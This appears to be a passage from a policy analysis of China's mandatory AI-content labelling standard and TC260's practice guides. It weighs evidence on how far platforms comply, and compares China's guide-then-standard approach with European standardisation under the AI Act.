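Yu reported an official figure of 150 billion labelled items from the main AI services in the first four months. MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026) gives an official total of 597 billion by September 2026 for 68 companies in Beijing alone. Those companies had also added labels to more than 800 million items as the items spread online.

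That is about one label on a platform for every 750 at the source. This low ratio may not mean poor compliance, because most AI output is probably chatbot answers that nobody posts. Neither official source gives the number of AI-made items people posted or how many of those had a label, so we can't judge compliance from them.

A survey by TC260's own secretariat found that 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels a month after the rules took effect, and 60% found them useful. This is decent evidence that labels became common, but the survey could not measure how many AI-generated videos lacked them, since people fooled by those videos would not know they were AI-generated.

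Outside observers have found unlabelled AI videos, though they haven't searched systematically. OCPL's researcher still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and RedNote in early June 2026, after several campaigns. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes unlabelled clips of ancient towns that could fool an untrained eye, as well as real footage with AI-made hills or buildings added. Both writers noticed fakes that were easy to spot, so their observations can't show how common unlabelled videos are and may miss the most convincing ones.

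*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of AI labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in the EU, notes that little independent research exists on what platforms actually do. No similar audit of Chinese platforms seems to be public, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could upload a few hundred AI-made videos to Douyin, half with their metadata and half without, along with some real videos, and count how many of each are labelled a day later.

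Some platforms have gone beyond the rules for their own reasons. In February Xiaohongshu said it would limit the reach of AI posts whose authors had not labelled them. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) links the decision to users' complaints about realistic fake videos of public figures. A platform that earns more from traffic than from being trusted might not limit such posts.

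### Guidance first, standard later

The best argument for China's approach is that a quick guide does not need to be good as long as somebody improves it before it becomes binding. Companies get early advice, and the committee learns what they find difficult before the national standard comes out.

The labelling rule began as a technical document and became a national standard, as did the chatbot requirements. TC260 published a practice guide on labelling generative AI content in August 2023, a draft of the mandatory standard in September 2024, and the final text in February 2025. Platforms ran pilots, and the design changed so that small websites could afford to comply.

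Europe has no real equivalent for the AI Act. JTC 21 is writing standards that must carry legal weight from their first edition, so mistakes matter more and members have more reason to argue. A non-binding guide on testing hiring tools, published in 2024, would have given the committee two years of experience to draw on.

But the pattern only works if the trial lasts long enough for people to learn from it. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide on home camera security. By 3 April at the latest, a working group was discussing a proposal to turn it into a national standard. The guide was still a draft, so nobody could have learned much from using it. People may still gain experience with the guide while the standard is being drafted, but in this case it looks more like a first draft of the standard than a trial.

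TC260 was writing the mandatory standard for companion chatbots alongside a CAC regulation so that the two would match. The final regulation came out in April 2026, and the standard now needs significant revision to fit it. JTC 21 had much the same problem when it began work before the AI Act was finished.

Keeping up with these documents also takes attention. A company that makes an AI agent in China has to track at least three standards projects and two draft guides, some of which are open for comment for only two weeks. Large firms have staff for this, and Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi helped write the January draft guide on AI applications. A start-up may learn about a guide only after its contents have become part of a national standard.

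### How the labelling standard and the wider output compare

GB 45438 took five and a half months to go from published draft to final text, or 18 months counting from the practice guide. It was completed faster than any other binding standard among the cases here, and the Chinese government met its target for drafting times even when measured over the full 18 months.

The standard is also among the most testable. Assessors can measure the visible label and read the hidden one. They would find it harder to agree on whether a visible label was necessary, and they have no benchmark for testing a platform's detection. The standard's main weakness is that a label can meet every requirement and still be lost when someone takes a screenshot, which more precise wording would not prevent.

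The labelling standard itself overlaps little with older rules because it fills in their details, though the new labels for short videos partly repeat it. Overlap is a more serious problem in TC260's wider programme, above all for agents, where projects multiplied before anyone had settled the definition of an agent.

The labelling standard is clearly in use, since the largest companies apply it and the CAC punishes firms that don't. The amount of AI content that still circulates without a label is unknown. There is far less evidence that companies use the rest of TC260's output. In 2025 the committee invited companies to submit examples of its AI security standards in practice, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on AI security standard application* (2025) reports that the committee's proposed list had nine cases. Companies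 that volunteer are likely to be the keenest users. For most of the practice guides, there is no public evidence of any use.
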